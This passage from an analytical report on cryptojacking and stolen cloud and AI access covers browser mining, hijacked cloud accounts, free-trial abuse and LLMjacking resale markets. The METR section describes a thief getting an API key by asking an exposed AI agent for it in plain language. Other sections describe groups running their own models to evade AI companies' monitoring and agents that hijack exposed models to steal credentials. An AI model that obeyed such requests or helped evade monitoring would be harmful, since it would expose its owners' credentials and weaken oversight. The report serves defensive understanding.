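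Websites that mined in their visitors' browsers give a rough idea of how many campaigns would have stopped anyway. These miners needed little maintenance from their operators, because they usually loaded their software from a mining service at each visit and the service could update it. Yet about 85% of the 1,725 websites that other researchers had identified as mining in March 2018 had stopped when Bijmans and colleagues revisited them in January 2019. The comparison with infected PCs is imperfect, because a website's owner may find and delete the miner. Still, the high dropout rate suggests that ordinary attrition could explain much of the decline in malware campaigns too.

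The April 2018 change seems to have ended some large campaigns. Five of the ten largest were last active that month and a sixth in May. One of them had earned about $8 million in 18 months. Ordinary attrition is unlikely to have ended so many long-running campaigns at once. Perhaps their operators had lost control of the machines, or had made enough money and didn't think an update was worth the trouble.

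The evidence for the later changes is weaker, and the 96% is the least reliable of the researchers' three figures. Five of the 15 largest campaigns were still active after April, and all five were still active after October. Three of these five had stopped by the March change, but at least two of the three were last active in February, before the change. The data also end in April 2019, about a month after the last change, and the researchers acknowledge that some operators may have been slow to update.

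Like a takedown, the end of a campaign did not necessarily stop its operator, and the researchers might have counted a fresh start as a new campaign. The changes are therefore better evidence about *T*, how long a success lasts, than about *q*. They suggest that many operators, including some very successful ones, lacked the attentiveness needed to keep stolen machines productive for years.

### Banned wallets

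Pools can also cut off an operator's income by refusing to pay a wallet. In September 2018 Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported Freebuf's wallets to the largest pools, and the following month one pool, minexmr, banned two of the wallets. Machines at 5,352 internet addresses had been mining for one and machines at 8,099 for the other. Together the two wallets had earned about 1,650 XMR, or 1% of the campaign's total.

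Freebuf's operator moved to a pool the campaign had used before. The campaign's payments then fell almost to nothing, but Monero's algorithm changed in the same month as the ban, so it's impossible to say how much each contributed. The campaign was still active in April 2019.

A smaller campaign, USA-138, more clearly made money. It mined at least 6,700 XMR, using machines at more than 13,000 IP addresses. When minexmr banned its main wallet, the operator went back to another pool it had used before, and was still receiving payments after the October algorithm change.

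Some pools refused to ban anyone. Minexmr cooperated, but it blocked only wallets with connections from many machines, so it missed operators who used an intermediary server. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil concluded that reporting wallets was not an effective countermeasure. A banned operator lost one source of income but still controlled the infected machines and could easily switch pools.

### Mining in the browser

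In September 2017 the German company Coinhive began offering a script that let a website mine Monero on its visitors' computers while they had the page open. Coinhive kept 30% of the coins and presented the service as an alternative to advertising. Many website owners used it without asking their visitors, and criminals added it to websites they had broken into.

Browser-based mining may be the least demanding form of cryptojacking. A website owner needed only a short piece of code that Coinhive supplied, without any malware or infected machines. More than half of the campaigns that Bijmans and colleagues identified didn't try to disguise the code.

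Running a large campaign took more work. Bijmans and colleagues checked about 49 million web domains, roughly a fifth of the total, and found about 10,000 websites mining without consent. They counted more than five websites as a campaign if the sites shared a feature, such as the account that received the coins. They found 204 campaigns covering 5,733 websites. The largest, with 987 websites, spread through plugins and themes for WordPress, a popular tool for building websites. Its operator tampered with the plugins and themes, which website owners then installed themselves, so the operator did not have to break into each site separately.

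Coinhive earned little for the average website that used it. According to *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining* (2018), Coinhive supplied about 1.18% of Monero's mining power and earned 1,271 XMR in four weeks, worth around $150,000. Its customers' 70% share would come to about $105,000. A few months later, Bijmans and colleagues found roughly 7,500 websites using Coinhive. Divided among only those sites, the customers' share would average about $14 a month each. There were surely more sites in the part of the web they didn't check, which would make the average lower.

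One reason is that few people visited these websites for long. *A Retrospective Analysis of User Exposure to (Illicit) Cryptocurrency Mining* (Holz, Perino and colleagues, 2020) studied traffic from North American university networks and from a European mobile provider with tens of millions of subscribers. Most users rarely if ever encountered a mining website, and those who did stayed only briefly. Thousands of hijacked websites can therefore supply very little computing power. The study also traced mining apps on cheap phones to manufacturers or suppliers. Like the makers of the XCPE television boxes, these companies could reach users through the devices they sold.

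Coinhive stopped mining on 8 March 2019, saying the business was no longer economically viable. Later that year, Varlioglu and colleagues revisited 2,770 websites that earlier researchers had caught mining in 2018 and found that only 24, about 1%, were still mining. This appears to show that thousands of operators depended on a single company.

But Bijmans and colleagues had checked the same list in February 2019, two weeks before Coinhive announced its closure, and found only 340 of the websites still mining. Most of the 2,770 had stopped while the service was still available. Coinhive's closure probably ended most of the rest, which suggests that few of those operators had the skill or the motivation to switch to another script. Some did switch. Varlioglu and colleagues found eight other scripts on the 24 surviving websites and traced them to 632 websites in all.

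Browser mining later recovered somewhat from a very low level. *The Dangerous Combo* (2022) cites a Symantec report of a 163% increase after the second quarter of 2020.

### Campaigns since 2019

Criminals didn't give up on mining. SonicWall (2023), a security company, recorded a 399% rise in cryptojacking in the first half of 2023. That figure counts attacks its own products detected, so it is evidence that many people tried to mine, but not that they earned much. *CryptoGuard* (2025) describes mining on servers and rented cloud machines as a greater threat than mining in browsers, because cloud machines offer far more computing power.

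*Cryptominers' Anatomy* (Dahan, 2025), a series by a researcher at the internet company Akamai, describes a campaign that had been active since at least June 2018 and controlled thousands of machines. It had earned at least 1,702 XMR (Monero), worth about $280,000 at the time of writing. Its malware could update itself, which had proved valuable when Monero's mining algorithm changed in 2018 and 2019. The largest campaign Dahan found mining Zephyr, another currency, had more than 1,400 active victims but had earned only $2,528.

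A third operator had written the miner and the programs that delivered it, set up the servers and added several defences against analysis. After at least four months, this campaign had earned about $180, less than many of the simple campaigns in Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's data, though it may have been preparation for something larger. Dahan selected these cases for their technical interest, so they can't show what share of campaigns earn little. But they fit the earlier pattern, and Dahan also thinks that simple miners with small profits are the most common kind. Many make no effort to hide and rely on infecting many machines indiscriminately.

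Defenders have since found a faster way to get operators banned. In a later part of *Cryptominers' Anatomy* (2025), Dahan describes posing as one of the long-running campaign's infected machines and submitting false results through the operator's main intermediary server until the pool banned the server. Thousands of machines had been hidden from the pool behind that server, so a single ban could cut them all off. The campaign's annual income fell by 76%, from almost $50,000 to about $12,000.

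Dahan got a smaller campaign's wallet banned by a different method, and its mining stopped. When Dahan ended the test, the mining recovered.

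## How do criminals run cloud servers on other people's bills?

Servers and power typically cost more than cryptocurrency mining brings in, according to Europol (2024), the EU's police agency, so anyone who pays for cloud servers to mine on will usually lose money. In 2021, Charles O. Parks III, a cryptocurrency influencer from Omaha, used more than $3.5 million worth of cloud computing to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York. At that rate, about 28 cents for each dollar of computing, mining is profitable only if somebody else pays for the servers.

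Criminals can take over a customer's account, open accounts under false pretences and never pay, or use up the free trials that providers offer to new customers. When an account is hijacked, the customer owes the bill unless the provider forgives it. The provider bears the cost of unpaid accounts and abused trials.

### Taking over customers' accounts

To mine cryptocurrency in someone else's cloud account, a criminal needs a working credential and must know the provider's system well enough to start machines and install a miner. The criminal doesn't have to pass an identity check, because the real customer already has. The criminal can also use whatever quota the provider has granted that customer.

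On 9 January 2024, Ukrainian police arrested a 29-year-old man in Mykolaiv. Police say he had broken into 1,500 accounts since 2021 using password-guessing software he wrote himself (The Record, *Ukrainian arrested for infecting US cloud provider with cryptomining malware*). He allegedly used more than a million virtual computers to mine over $2 million in cryptocurrency. A virtual computer is a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate machine, and a customer can create or delete one in moments.

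The authorities did not name the provider. Ukrainian police said the accounts belonged to a subsidiary of one of the world's largest e-commerce companies, while Europol referred to a cloud provider's users. The two descriptions are consistent if the subsidiary is the cloud provider.

The police probably reached the figure of a million computers by counting every machine he ever created. That is about 670 per account, or roughly one new machine per account per day over two years. He earned only about $2 from each, so most of them can't have run for long. The figure is better evidence of how thoroughly he automated the work than of how much computing power he had at any one time.

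Guessing passwords doesn't require discovering anything new, and a wrong guess has almost no consequences, as with Mirai. But the suspect could program, and he must have known the provider's system well enough to manage machines in 1,500 accounts. He may also have had help. Police were still looking for accomplices and investigating possible links to pro-Russian hacking groups, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Behind $2 Million Cryptocurrency Mining Scheme Arrested in Ukraine*.

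The provider went to Europol in January 2023, at least a year after the hacking began, and the arrest came a year later. The operation lasted a long time, though individual accounts may not have, because an operator with 1,500 accounts can lose some every week and carry on.

Ukrainian police later arrested a 35-year-old man from Poltava whom they accuse of breaking into more than 5,000 accounts at an international hosting company and mining on its servers. Antoniuk reports in *Ukrainian police arrest hacker who used hosting firm's servers to mine cryptocurrency* that he allegedly searched public sources for weaknesses in companies' systems. Investigators found accounts on hacker forums, mining scripts and tools for remotely controlling other people's computers. He also moved house often to avoid being found, which suggests more practical knowledge than many operators have.

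Police say the Poltava man had been carrying out cyberattacks since at least 2018. According to ITC.ua, they also said the hosting company was not his only target, so he may not have been mining there the whole time.

It's hard to tell which of the two Ukrainian operations was larger, because the $4.5 million in the Poltava case is a police estimate of the hosting company's losses, while the $2 million in the Mykolaiv case is the suspect's earnings. Police did not disclose what the Poltava man earned. If both men had earned 28 cents per dollar of computing, as Parks did, the Poltava man would have made about $1.3 million, and the Mykolaiv suspect would have used about $7 million of computing, or nearly $5,000 per account. These are rough guesses because the rate depends on the machines, the currency mined and its price.

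### From break-in to mining

Mining in a hijacked account pays only until somebody stops it, so operators have reason to start quickly. Google studied 50 compromised cloud machines in 2021 and found that 86% had been used for mining. In 58% of cases, the mining software arrived within 22 seconds of the break-in, according to SC Magazine. That is too fast to do by hand, and Google concluded that the intruders had scripted the whole process. Mechler and Rosenblatt (2021), of Google, describe the machines as improperly secured, so the speed doesn't show that the intruders could have broken into well-defended ones.

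Those 22 seconds start at the break-in. A leaked key can be abused before its owner notices the leak. Programmers sometimes publish keys by accident in code they post on GitHub, a site for sharing software. In October 2023 the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that an intruder had spent two years collecting such keys within minutes after they appeared and using them to mine cryptocurrency on Amazon's cloud, according to SecurityWeek.

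Other leaked keys stay useful for years. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes an intruder who got into a victim's systems in late 2025 with Amazon keys that had probably leaked in a 2022 breach of a company that stores passwords. If so, nobody had replaced those keys in about three years.

Providers can shorten this period. Google works with partners to find leaked credentials and lets customers have leaked keys disabled automatically, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons H2 2025 Report* (2025). Because attackers and providers both automate their searches, someone looking for keys by hand has little chance of finding one that still works and is not already being exploited, at least on closely watched public sites.

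### Quotas and billing alerts

*GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025. An intruder used stolen credentials with near-administrator powers to mine cryptocurrency in the accounts of multiple AWS customers. The intruder's scripts first checked each account's quota, which limits how many machines it can run, and what the credentials allowed. Miners were running within ten minutes of the intruder gaining access.

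In the attack that AWS describes in detail, the intruder set up 14 groups of machines, each with a target of 20 machines and a maximum of 999. The total was 280 machines to begin with and almost 14,000 at most. When the groups had used up their share of the account's quota, the intruder started more machines separately to use the rest. The amount of computing power the intruder could get from the account depended on the quota rather than on ambition or skill.

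A billing alert notifies the customer when spending passes a chosen amount, but it normally leaves the machines running, so it helps only if somebody reads it and acts. A low quota limits the loss in the meantime. If each machine costs $1 an hour and the customer sees the alert after 12 hours, a quota of 280 machines would limit the loss to $3,360, while 14,000 machines would cost $168,000.

Quotas limit an operator less when he has many accounts. The Ukrainian suspects allegedly had 1,500 and 5,000 accounts, so even a modest quota on each could add up to a lot of computing power.

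The intruder in the Amazon campaign seems to have known little about the customers beyond what the scripts could look up. This was enough to start mining quickly, but it also made the intrusion conspicuous. Amazon's monitoring detected the credentials being used from unusual networks and locations, and to run commands that were not normal for those accounts.

The intruder tried to keep control of the machines by switching on a protection against accidental deletion, which owners had to switch off before they could delete the machines. AWS says it alerted customers quickly, but its post also promotes its monitoring service and leaves out how many customers were affected, how long the miners ran and what they cost. The intruder's mining package was downloaded more than 100,000 times, but that isn't a count of victims, because one account could have downloaded it many times.

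Stolen credentials do not always give an intruder this much control. In a cryptocurrency theft that Google Cloud (2025) investigated, a North Korean group found long-term Amazon keys on an employee's computer. The keys were valid, but the company also required a code or approval from a separate device for anything sensitive. The group probably got around this by stealing the employee's session cookies, a type of session token. An intruder who knew less might not have managed that. The group then stole several million dollars.

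### How intruders get in, and what they want

Google Cloud publishes figures on how intruders enter its customers' systems. They changed a great deal during 2025.

| Way in | January to June 2025 | July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or missing credentials | 47.1% | 27.2% |
| Mistakes in settings | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| Exposed control panels or APIs | 11.8% | 4.9% |
| Leaked credentials | 2.9% | not listed |
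| Flaws in customers' software | 2.9% | 44.5% |

At face value, these figures suggest that cloud systems became harder for people with little technical skill to break into. Exploiting a software flaw requires at least a working program, whereas almost anyone can get in when no password is set. Google Cloud thinks its own stronger default settings and protection of credentials may have pushed intruders towards software flaws.

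The samples may be too small to support much of a trend. The percentages for the first half of the year all match whole numbers of incidents out of 34, and those for the second half match whole numbers out of 81. Much larger samples could produce the same percentages, but if there were only 34 incidents, the 2.9% for leaked credentials was a single incident. Google also warns that the data may not represent all its customers. Some attacks in the second half exploited two serious flaws in other companies' software, so the increase may partly reflect which flaws happened to be available.

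One of those flaws, React2Shell, affected a popular tool for building websites. Intruders were using it to install miners within about 48 hours of its public disclosure. They had to follow the news and act before website owners did, but they did not have to find the flaw themselves.

An intruder who enters through a flaw like this controls a server, but not necessarily the account that pays for it. The intruder can mine on that server but can't start others without finding a suitable credential. The owner's bill may hardly change, so the owner has one less way to notice the intrusion.

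Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, reported very different figures for the same six months. Among its clients, who use various cloud providers, intruders got in through stolen or misused identities in 83% of cases and through software flaws in only 2%. The intruders' aims were different too, and Mandiant does not list mining among them. They targeted data in 73% of intrusions, and in 5% they took over a victim's cloud services to attack others, for example by hosting fake login pages.

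This doesn't mean criminals had given up mining in the cloud since 2021, when Google found miners on 86% of the compromised machines. Companies hire Mandiant for serious breaches, and probably few would hire it over a miner they could delete themselves. Google's figures on how attackers get in cover only its own cloud, and Amazon sees only its own customers. No provider can say what share of all hijacked accounts are used for mining, or how many operators try and fail.

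Stolen accounts also have more uses than they did in 2021. Some thieves now use them to get access to AI models, which has left victims with bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026).

### Opening accounts and not paying

Parks got his computing power without breaking into anything. From January to August 2021, he registered numerous accounts with two cloud providers under various names, using email addresses from companies he ran, such as MultiMillionaire LLC. He used over $2.5 million of services from a provider based in Seattle and over $969,000 from one based in Redmond, according to CryptoPotato.

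New customers normally start with low quotas and pay as they go, so Parks had to persuade the providers to trust him. He told one provider that he was building an online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once. He had no training company and no students, but the story explained why a small business would need so many machines. The providers gave him higher levels of service and let him pay later, according to *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2024). The extra services included graphics processors (GPUs), according to SecurityWeek, which are specialized chips that can mine some currencies much faster than ordinary processors.

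When the providers asked about his unusual usage and growing debts, Parks put them off. One provider suspended accounts, but this barely slowed him down. Reddick, in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*, reports that Parks had five accounts there and twice began using a new one within a day of a suspension for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity". He lost little when an account was suspended because he had not paid for the computing, so *c*, as used earlier, was close to zero.

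In a YouTube video in September 2022, Parks boasted that he had spent ten days writing "a really nice crypto script" and then didn't work for the rest of the year. This is weak evidence of how long the work took, because he was selling himself as an expert on getting rich. Even if the ten days are accurate, they cover only the programming, which may have been easier than opening the accounts, deflecting questions and laundering the money through exchanges, banks and a marketplace for digital art and collectibles.

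Parks tried to avoid attention by moving money in sums of $9,999 or less to stay under a $10,000 reporting threshold. But he also opened accounts through a company named CP3O LLC, and CP3O was the name he used online. Even when an identity check fails to stop a fraud, it can still give investigators a name. Using his own companies was careless, although a registered business with its own email address may have helped convince the providers.

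Police arrested Parks in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the scheme ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. He also had to give up $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz, with the amount he must repay the providers still undecided. The arrest came far too late to save the providers any money. Parks had almost uninterrupted access for eight months, even though *q* was high for him in the end.

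### Using up free trials

Many providers give new customers a small amount of free computing to try the service. An operator can abuse these trials without a stolen credential or a convincing story about a business. The provider bears the cost, but each trial is worth so little that the operator needs a great many of them.

Suppose a trial provides $10 worth of computing. Matching the $3.5 million that Parks used would take 350,000 trials. At five minutes per account, one person signing up by hand would need more than 14 years of full-time work. At Parks's rate, each trial would produce about $2.80 in cryptocurrency, or roughly $34 per hour of signing up. If the provider closed nine accounts in ten before they could mine, earnings would fall to $3.40 an hour. Trials may also exclude the fastest machines, which would reduce earnings further.

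These numbers are invented, but they show why abusing trials on a large scale requires automation. The operator needs programs that sign up for accounts, start a miner in each one, detect when the provider closes an account and replace it. That takes more technical skill than using one stolen account with a large quota, even though the reward for each account is much smaller. The operator loses almost nothing when a sign-up is rejected, and police are unlikely to investigate the loss of $10. A person who can't automate the work is unlikely to be arrested, but won't get much computing power.

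Identity checks can make fake trial accounts unprofitable without catching every false customer. A provider may ask for a payment card or phone number before it grants a trial, and the operator then needs a new one for each account. If a new identity costs more than $2.80, a miner loses money on every trial. Someone who wanted the computing power itself could spend up to $10, because that is what the same amount would cost to buy legitimately.

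## Is access to AI models and AI chips stolen in the same way?

A thief who can mine cryptocurrency on a stolen cloud account can often use the account for AI too, because the largest cloud providers sell access to AI models as well as servers. The thief can send questions to a hosted model, which a provider or AI company runs on its own computers. The thief then gets only answers and can't change the model, and the company can watch for misuse and cancel the key. The thief can instead take over servers with GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, and use them for anything, including running an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

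Getting answers from a hosted model is the easier of the two, and there is much more evidence about it.

### The first thefts

The cloud security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes intruders who stole cloud credentials and tried to use them on ten hosted AI services. They got the credentials from a server running an outdated version of Laravel, a popular tool for building websites. The flaw they used had been public since 2021, so they didn't have to discover it. Sysdig believed they planned to sell the access to other criminals while the account's owner paid the bill.

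Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes what people did with stolen access over the next few months. The company counted more than 85,000 requests to Amazon's AI service, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July. About 95% of the prompts were for role play, in which the user chats with the model as if it were a character in a story, and most of these conversations were sexual. One user was a student at a Russian university who was building a chatbot for a degree project, to give students their timetables and grades. Amazon had restricted its services in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

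The student pasted in enough personal detail for Sysdig to identify the university. But the student may not have stolen the credentials. Sysdig thinks the questions passed through a bot hosted outside Russia, and its operator probably needed more skill than its users. Sysdig's sample also over-represents careless users, because Sysdig could read the questions only in accounts where the thieves had left a record of them.

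The earliest thieves used the models the account's owner had already switched on. By September 2024, thieves were trying to switch on others. At least one attempt succeeded, while others failed because the requests lacked a required form. A thief can try again after this kind of mistake, so *c*, the loss from a failed attempt, is close to zero.

Sysdig calculated that a thief using the most expensive models of the time could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day. This was an estimate of what was possible, not an actual bill, but bills of that size came later.

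### Reselling access

As with mining, thieves move quickly when a key leaks. GBHackers (2025) describes an experiment in which Entro Labs published working Amazon keys on sites such as GitHub. Intruders began exploring what the keys could do after 17 minutes on average, and nine at the fastest.

Companies that run AI models on their own servers sometimes leave them open to the internet without requiring a key or password. An outsider who finds one of these models can use the company's chips for free, but only to ask the model questions, unless they can also take over the server.

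Pillar Security, another security company, put decoys online that imitated exposed AI systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions on them between December 2025 and January 2026 (Cohen and Fogel, 2026, *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*). The campaign was run as a complete business that found exposed systems, tested them and resold access. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports that Pillar traced it to one person, whose aliases include Hecker. If one person did run all of it, the business can't have needed many specialists. Because the 35,000 sessions were on decoys, they show how hard the operator was looking but not how many real systems the operator got into.

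Morin (2026) concludes in *LLMjacking* that compromising AI systems no longer takes any technical skill, because people can buy access. This is probably true of buyers who only want a model's answers, but they still depend on a seller who can find keys, test them and replace them when they stop working.

Prices vary a lot. In the first large campaign, sellers charged 40 to 60% less than the retail price, according to Techzine. In September 2026 John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told the *Financial Times* about discounts of up to 97%. The top ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, which a 97% discount would cut to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company bans the account, according to 龙's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese-language report of Hultquist's interview.

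A seller would make that promise only if bans are common and new accounts are cheap. So *T* seems to be short for each account but much longer for the seller's business.

Techzine also reports that the average price of an account doubled in 2026. The price may have risen because AI accounts became harder to steal, because demand grew faster than supply, or because the accounts came with better models.

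Some cheap access to AI models doesn't involve stolen credentials. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes people signing up for AI services in bulk under invented identities, using throwaway email addresses. Okta, which provides login systems for other companies, thinks these people were very probably in China, where the leading American models can't be used directly. This resembles the abuse of free trials for mining, which also relies on automation.

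### Bills of up to $1 million

The largest known losses are reported in the November 2026 study by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, based on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins. Charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organizations before they cut off the thieves, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). By comparison, Parks, the influencer who tricked two cloud providers in 2021, used about $14,000 worth of computing a day.

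The researchers contrast these sudden bills with the gradual cost of cryptojacking. One likely reason for the difference is that a miner has to start many servers to spend $100,000 in a day, and may reach the account's quota first. A thief using a hosted model doesn't have to start any servers, because the provider already has the model running and charges by the amount of text. AI services also limit how fast a customer can send requests, but a thief gets whatever limits the victim has arranged.

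The study describes "LLM mixers", services that pool stolen keys and resell the access. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) reports that one offered unlimited use for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate plan. The researchers linked this service to an actor who made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left a victim with nearly $1 million in charges. Paying that bill would take about 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60. Google thinks the service relies on stolen keys to make a profit.

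It isn't clear whether those eight hours alone cost nearly $1 million. If they did, each call cost roughly $2, and the victim lost about $125,000 an hour. "Exceeding $100,000" would then be a strangely low figure for the worst days in the study. The $1 million may have built up over a longer period, in which case each call cost less.

These losses are not typical either. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) points out that Google gives no count of incidents or victims, so the figures describe large cases that Google chose to publish. Mandiant's clients are also more likely than other companies to have suffered a serious break-in.

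Business Standard (2026) reports that running up a victim's AI bill was the most common way of causing damage in the attacks on AI systems that the security company CrowdStrike recorded over the past year. But CrowdStrike's definition covers attackers who raise the bill to hurt the victim and may have no use for the AI's answers, so the finding doesn't show how often people steal AI access because they want to use it.

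### How much skill these thefts took

Most intruders in the Google and Mandiant study got in with exposed or stolen credentials. One group used a badly configured key to get into a cloud server and from there reached an AI service. It also set up a fake page for joining a community of AI users, where it persuaded people to paste in text containing a session token. The token let the group into their accounts without a password or second login check. The group didn't need a software flaw to do this, but it had to understand how the AI service kept users logged in and what its victims would believe.

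Many intruders then searched the victim's code and databases for more credentials and used them to gain more control. That takes a good knowledge of cloud systems and probably a fair amount of patience. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one intruder who kept replacing their temporary accounts while watching the provider's billing page to see how much the victim was being charged.

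At the other extreme, some people get a company's customer service chatbot to write code for them, which The Hacker News treats as the mildest form of the same abuse. This takes no credential and almost no skill, but it yields only the answers that one chatbot provides.

A thief could therefore get some AI access while knowing very little. The people who ran up the largest bills seem to have known much more, although a thief who knew little but happened to find a key with high limits could also have run up a large bill.

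### METR's missing credits

In March 2026, a thief stole about $600,000 in AI credits from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR later published an account of how it happened.

A METR researcher was running AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) on a personal rented server. The researcher reached them through a web app written by an AI system and meant the app to require a Google login. But a flaw turned off the login check without warning, so for several days anyone on the internet could use the app. The server also held a key to METR's account for publicly available models.

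According to METR (2026), the thief probably found the app by looking through newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The thief then asked one of the agents for its key in ordinary language. This takes less skill than searching a server's files, but the thief also knew how to set up a lasting way back into the server.

The thief used the key for three weeks. METR gives three reasons why it didn't notice:

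- METR often runs very large tests, and its staff were used to odd error messages, including warnings about usage limits that didn't always reflect heavy use.
- The internal page where staff could check usage didn't show everyone when requests were running into those limits.
- The AI company had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to set a natural ceiling, and METR had no way to put a spending limit on that kind of key.

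The theft ended when staff realized the extra usage wasn't part of a test. They traced it to the researcher's server, shut the server down and replaced every credential on it. METR and an outside security company found no sign that the thief got any further. The key gave access only to public models, because METR keeps access to unreleased models and other sensitive material separate.

The thief was lucky in the victim. Many organizations would have questioned an extra $600,000 on their bill, but this one had no bill, and its own work regularly caused jumps in usage. An outsider could hardly have known that. So a thief who searches enough possible victims can do well without knowing much about any particular one, much as Mirai's makers did not need to know which cameras still had their factory passwords.

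In METR's other incident that year, somebody warned it in early May that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been after access to the most advanced models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for flaws, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. METR responded by turning off nearly all its public services.

During this campaign the attackers tested a tool on METR's website that had a flaw that could have exposed unpublished results, including some from sensitive models. The attackers apparently never noticed the flaw, but an independent security researcher found it and reported it for a reward. METR doesn't say whether the same people were behind both incidents. The more elaborate attack failed, while the simpler one got three weeks of free AI access, which suggests that the victim's mistakes mattered at least as much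 as the attackers' skill.

The failure in May probably had little effect on the attackers either. METR mentions no arrests, and the attackers could presumably use the same tools against someone else.

### Servers with AI chips

A thief who wants to run their own model has more to do. They have to choose an open-weight model, find GPUs with enough memory to hold it, and get it running. The largest models need several GPUs working together. Cloud providers may also be slow to grant GPUs to a customer who has never used them, and Parks got his by lying about his business.

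Hultquist told the *Financial Times* that criminals and state-backed groups break into companies' cloud servers and install their own AI models there, leaving the victims to pay. He compared this to earlier hackers installing mining software.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) gives two examples. Google suspects a group it calls UNC6508, and links to China, of running open-weight models inside cloud systems that the group had broken into. The group has spent years attacking academic, medical and military research institutions. In the second example, from April 2026, somebody used an exposed GitHub token to start servers with powerful GPUs at a victim's expense.

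UNC6508 appears to have gone to this trouble to avoid monitoring. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) explains that AI companies monitor how people use their hosted models, and that a group can avoid this by running its own copy of a model. UNC6508 is a long-running espionage group, so its success is weak evidence of what a thief with little knowledge could do. The April case is closer to an ordinary cloud theft, since a leaked token and some knowledge of how to start servers may have been enough.

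SiliconANGLE doesn't report how many GPUs the intruders took over in either case or how long they kept them. The two cases are good evidence that people steal access to AI chips, but they don't show whether anyone has held a large number for long.

Stolen access to a hosted model can also help a thief acquire other computers. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, October 2026) reports that attackers built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The agent uses the victims' models to work out how to carry out further thefts, which can include stealing general computing power.

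Google's September report describes a similar case. An attacker who had broken into an organization's cloud systems combined an AI coding chatbot with a set of written instructions. The resulting system stole thousands of credentials in under six hours and dealt with technical problems without anyone's help. However, the attacker had done the break-in and written the instructions, and Google said it had not yet seen criminals use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

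### Whether ordinary AI use hides theft

Hultquist expects companies to be especially vulnerable just after they adopt AI, when a sharp rise in computing costs looks normal and an intruder's use could go unnoticed. METR's experience supports this, although METR was an extreme case because its work is testing AI models and it wasn't paying for the ones the thief used.

How easily a theft is noticed also depends on how much the victim normally spends. METR's thief used about $29,000 worth of credits a day. At a company that normally spends $1,000 a day on AI, that would multiply the bill by 30, and anyone who checked it would probably notice. At a company that spends $1 million a day, it would add about 3%, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. As legitimate spending grows, thieves should be able to take more without being noticed.

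But Sugue reports that several victims in the Google and Mandiant study had never switched on the AI services in their cloud accounts before the intruders did, so any AI charge should have looked suspicious. The thieves could still run up a bill before anyone looked, and a company that doesn't use AI has little reason to watch its AI spending.

More AI use could therefore make some thefts easier to spot, if it leads companies to start checking their AI spending. Cloud providers can warn a customer about unusual charges, but only if the customer has set up the alerts, as Allan Juma of the security company ESET told Tredger. A hard spending cap is more reliable, because it stops the theft even when nobody reads the warning. But a cap can also interrupt the company's own work, so a business that depends on AI may set it high, which lets a thief spend up to that amount.

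## How much of the necessary knowledge can be bought or copied?

People who buy stolen AI access can leave finding and testing keys to the seller. Criminals also sell infected machines, mining malware and technical support. An operator who buys these can therefore look more capable than they are, and a newcomer may be able to start without knowledge that the first operators needed.

### From skilled individuals to paid services

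In the 1980s and early 1990s, computer crime was mostly the work of a few fairly skilled people who built their own tools. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how this changed. Beginners started using tools that others had written, often without understanding them. The tools were hard to use, so a second market developed for help with setting them up. Sellers then found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and charge for access. This is cybercrime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of ready-made criminal tools, infected machines and support.

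Many customers of ZeuS, the bank-robbing malware mentioned earlier, lacked the knowledge to run it even when it was free. Collier, Clayton and colleagues explain in *Cybercrime is (often) boring* that criminals at first bought a copy for several thousand dollars, adapted it to a particular bank and spread it themselves. After somebody leaked the source code, nobody needed to pay for the malware, and sellers switched to charging a monthly fee to configure and maintain it.

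Lusthaus (2025) describes an industry that now includes coders, managers, entrepreneurs and street criminals, some working in groups that resemble firms. How much a customer still needs to know depends on what they buy. Somebody who buys a mining program doesn't need to write one, but still has to get it onto other people's computers. Paying for installations removes that task too. Renting a working botnet also removes most of the upkeep and lowers the skill barrier to "near zero", according to *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers.

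In a customer review praising a botnet seller, one forum user wrote that the seller had set him up within minutes and that he was now mining about $40 of the cryptocurrency Zcash a day. That rate would come to $14,600 a year. He planned to add machines and quit his job. The seller may have written the review.

### What a beginner could afford

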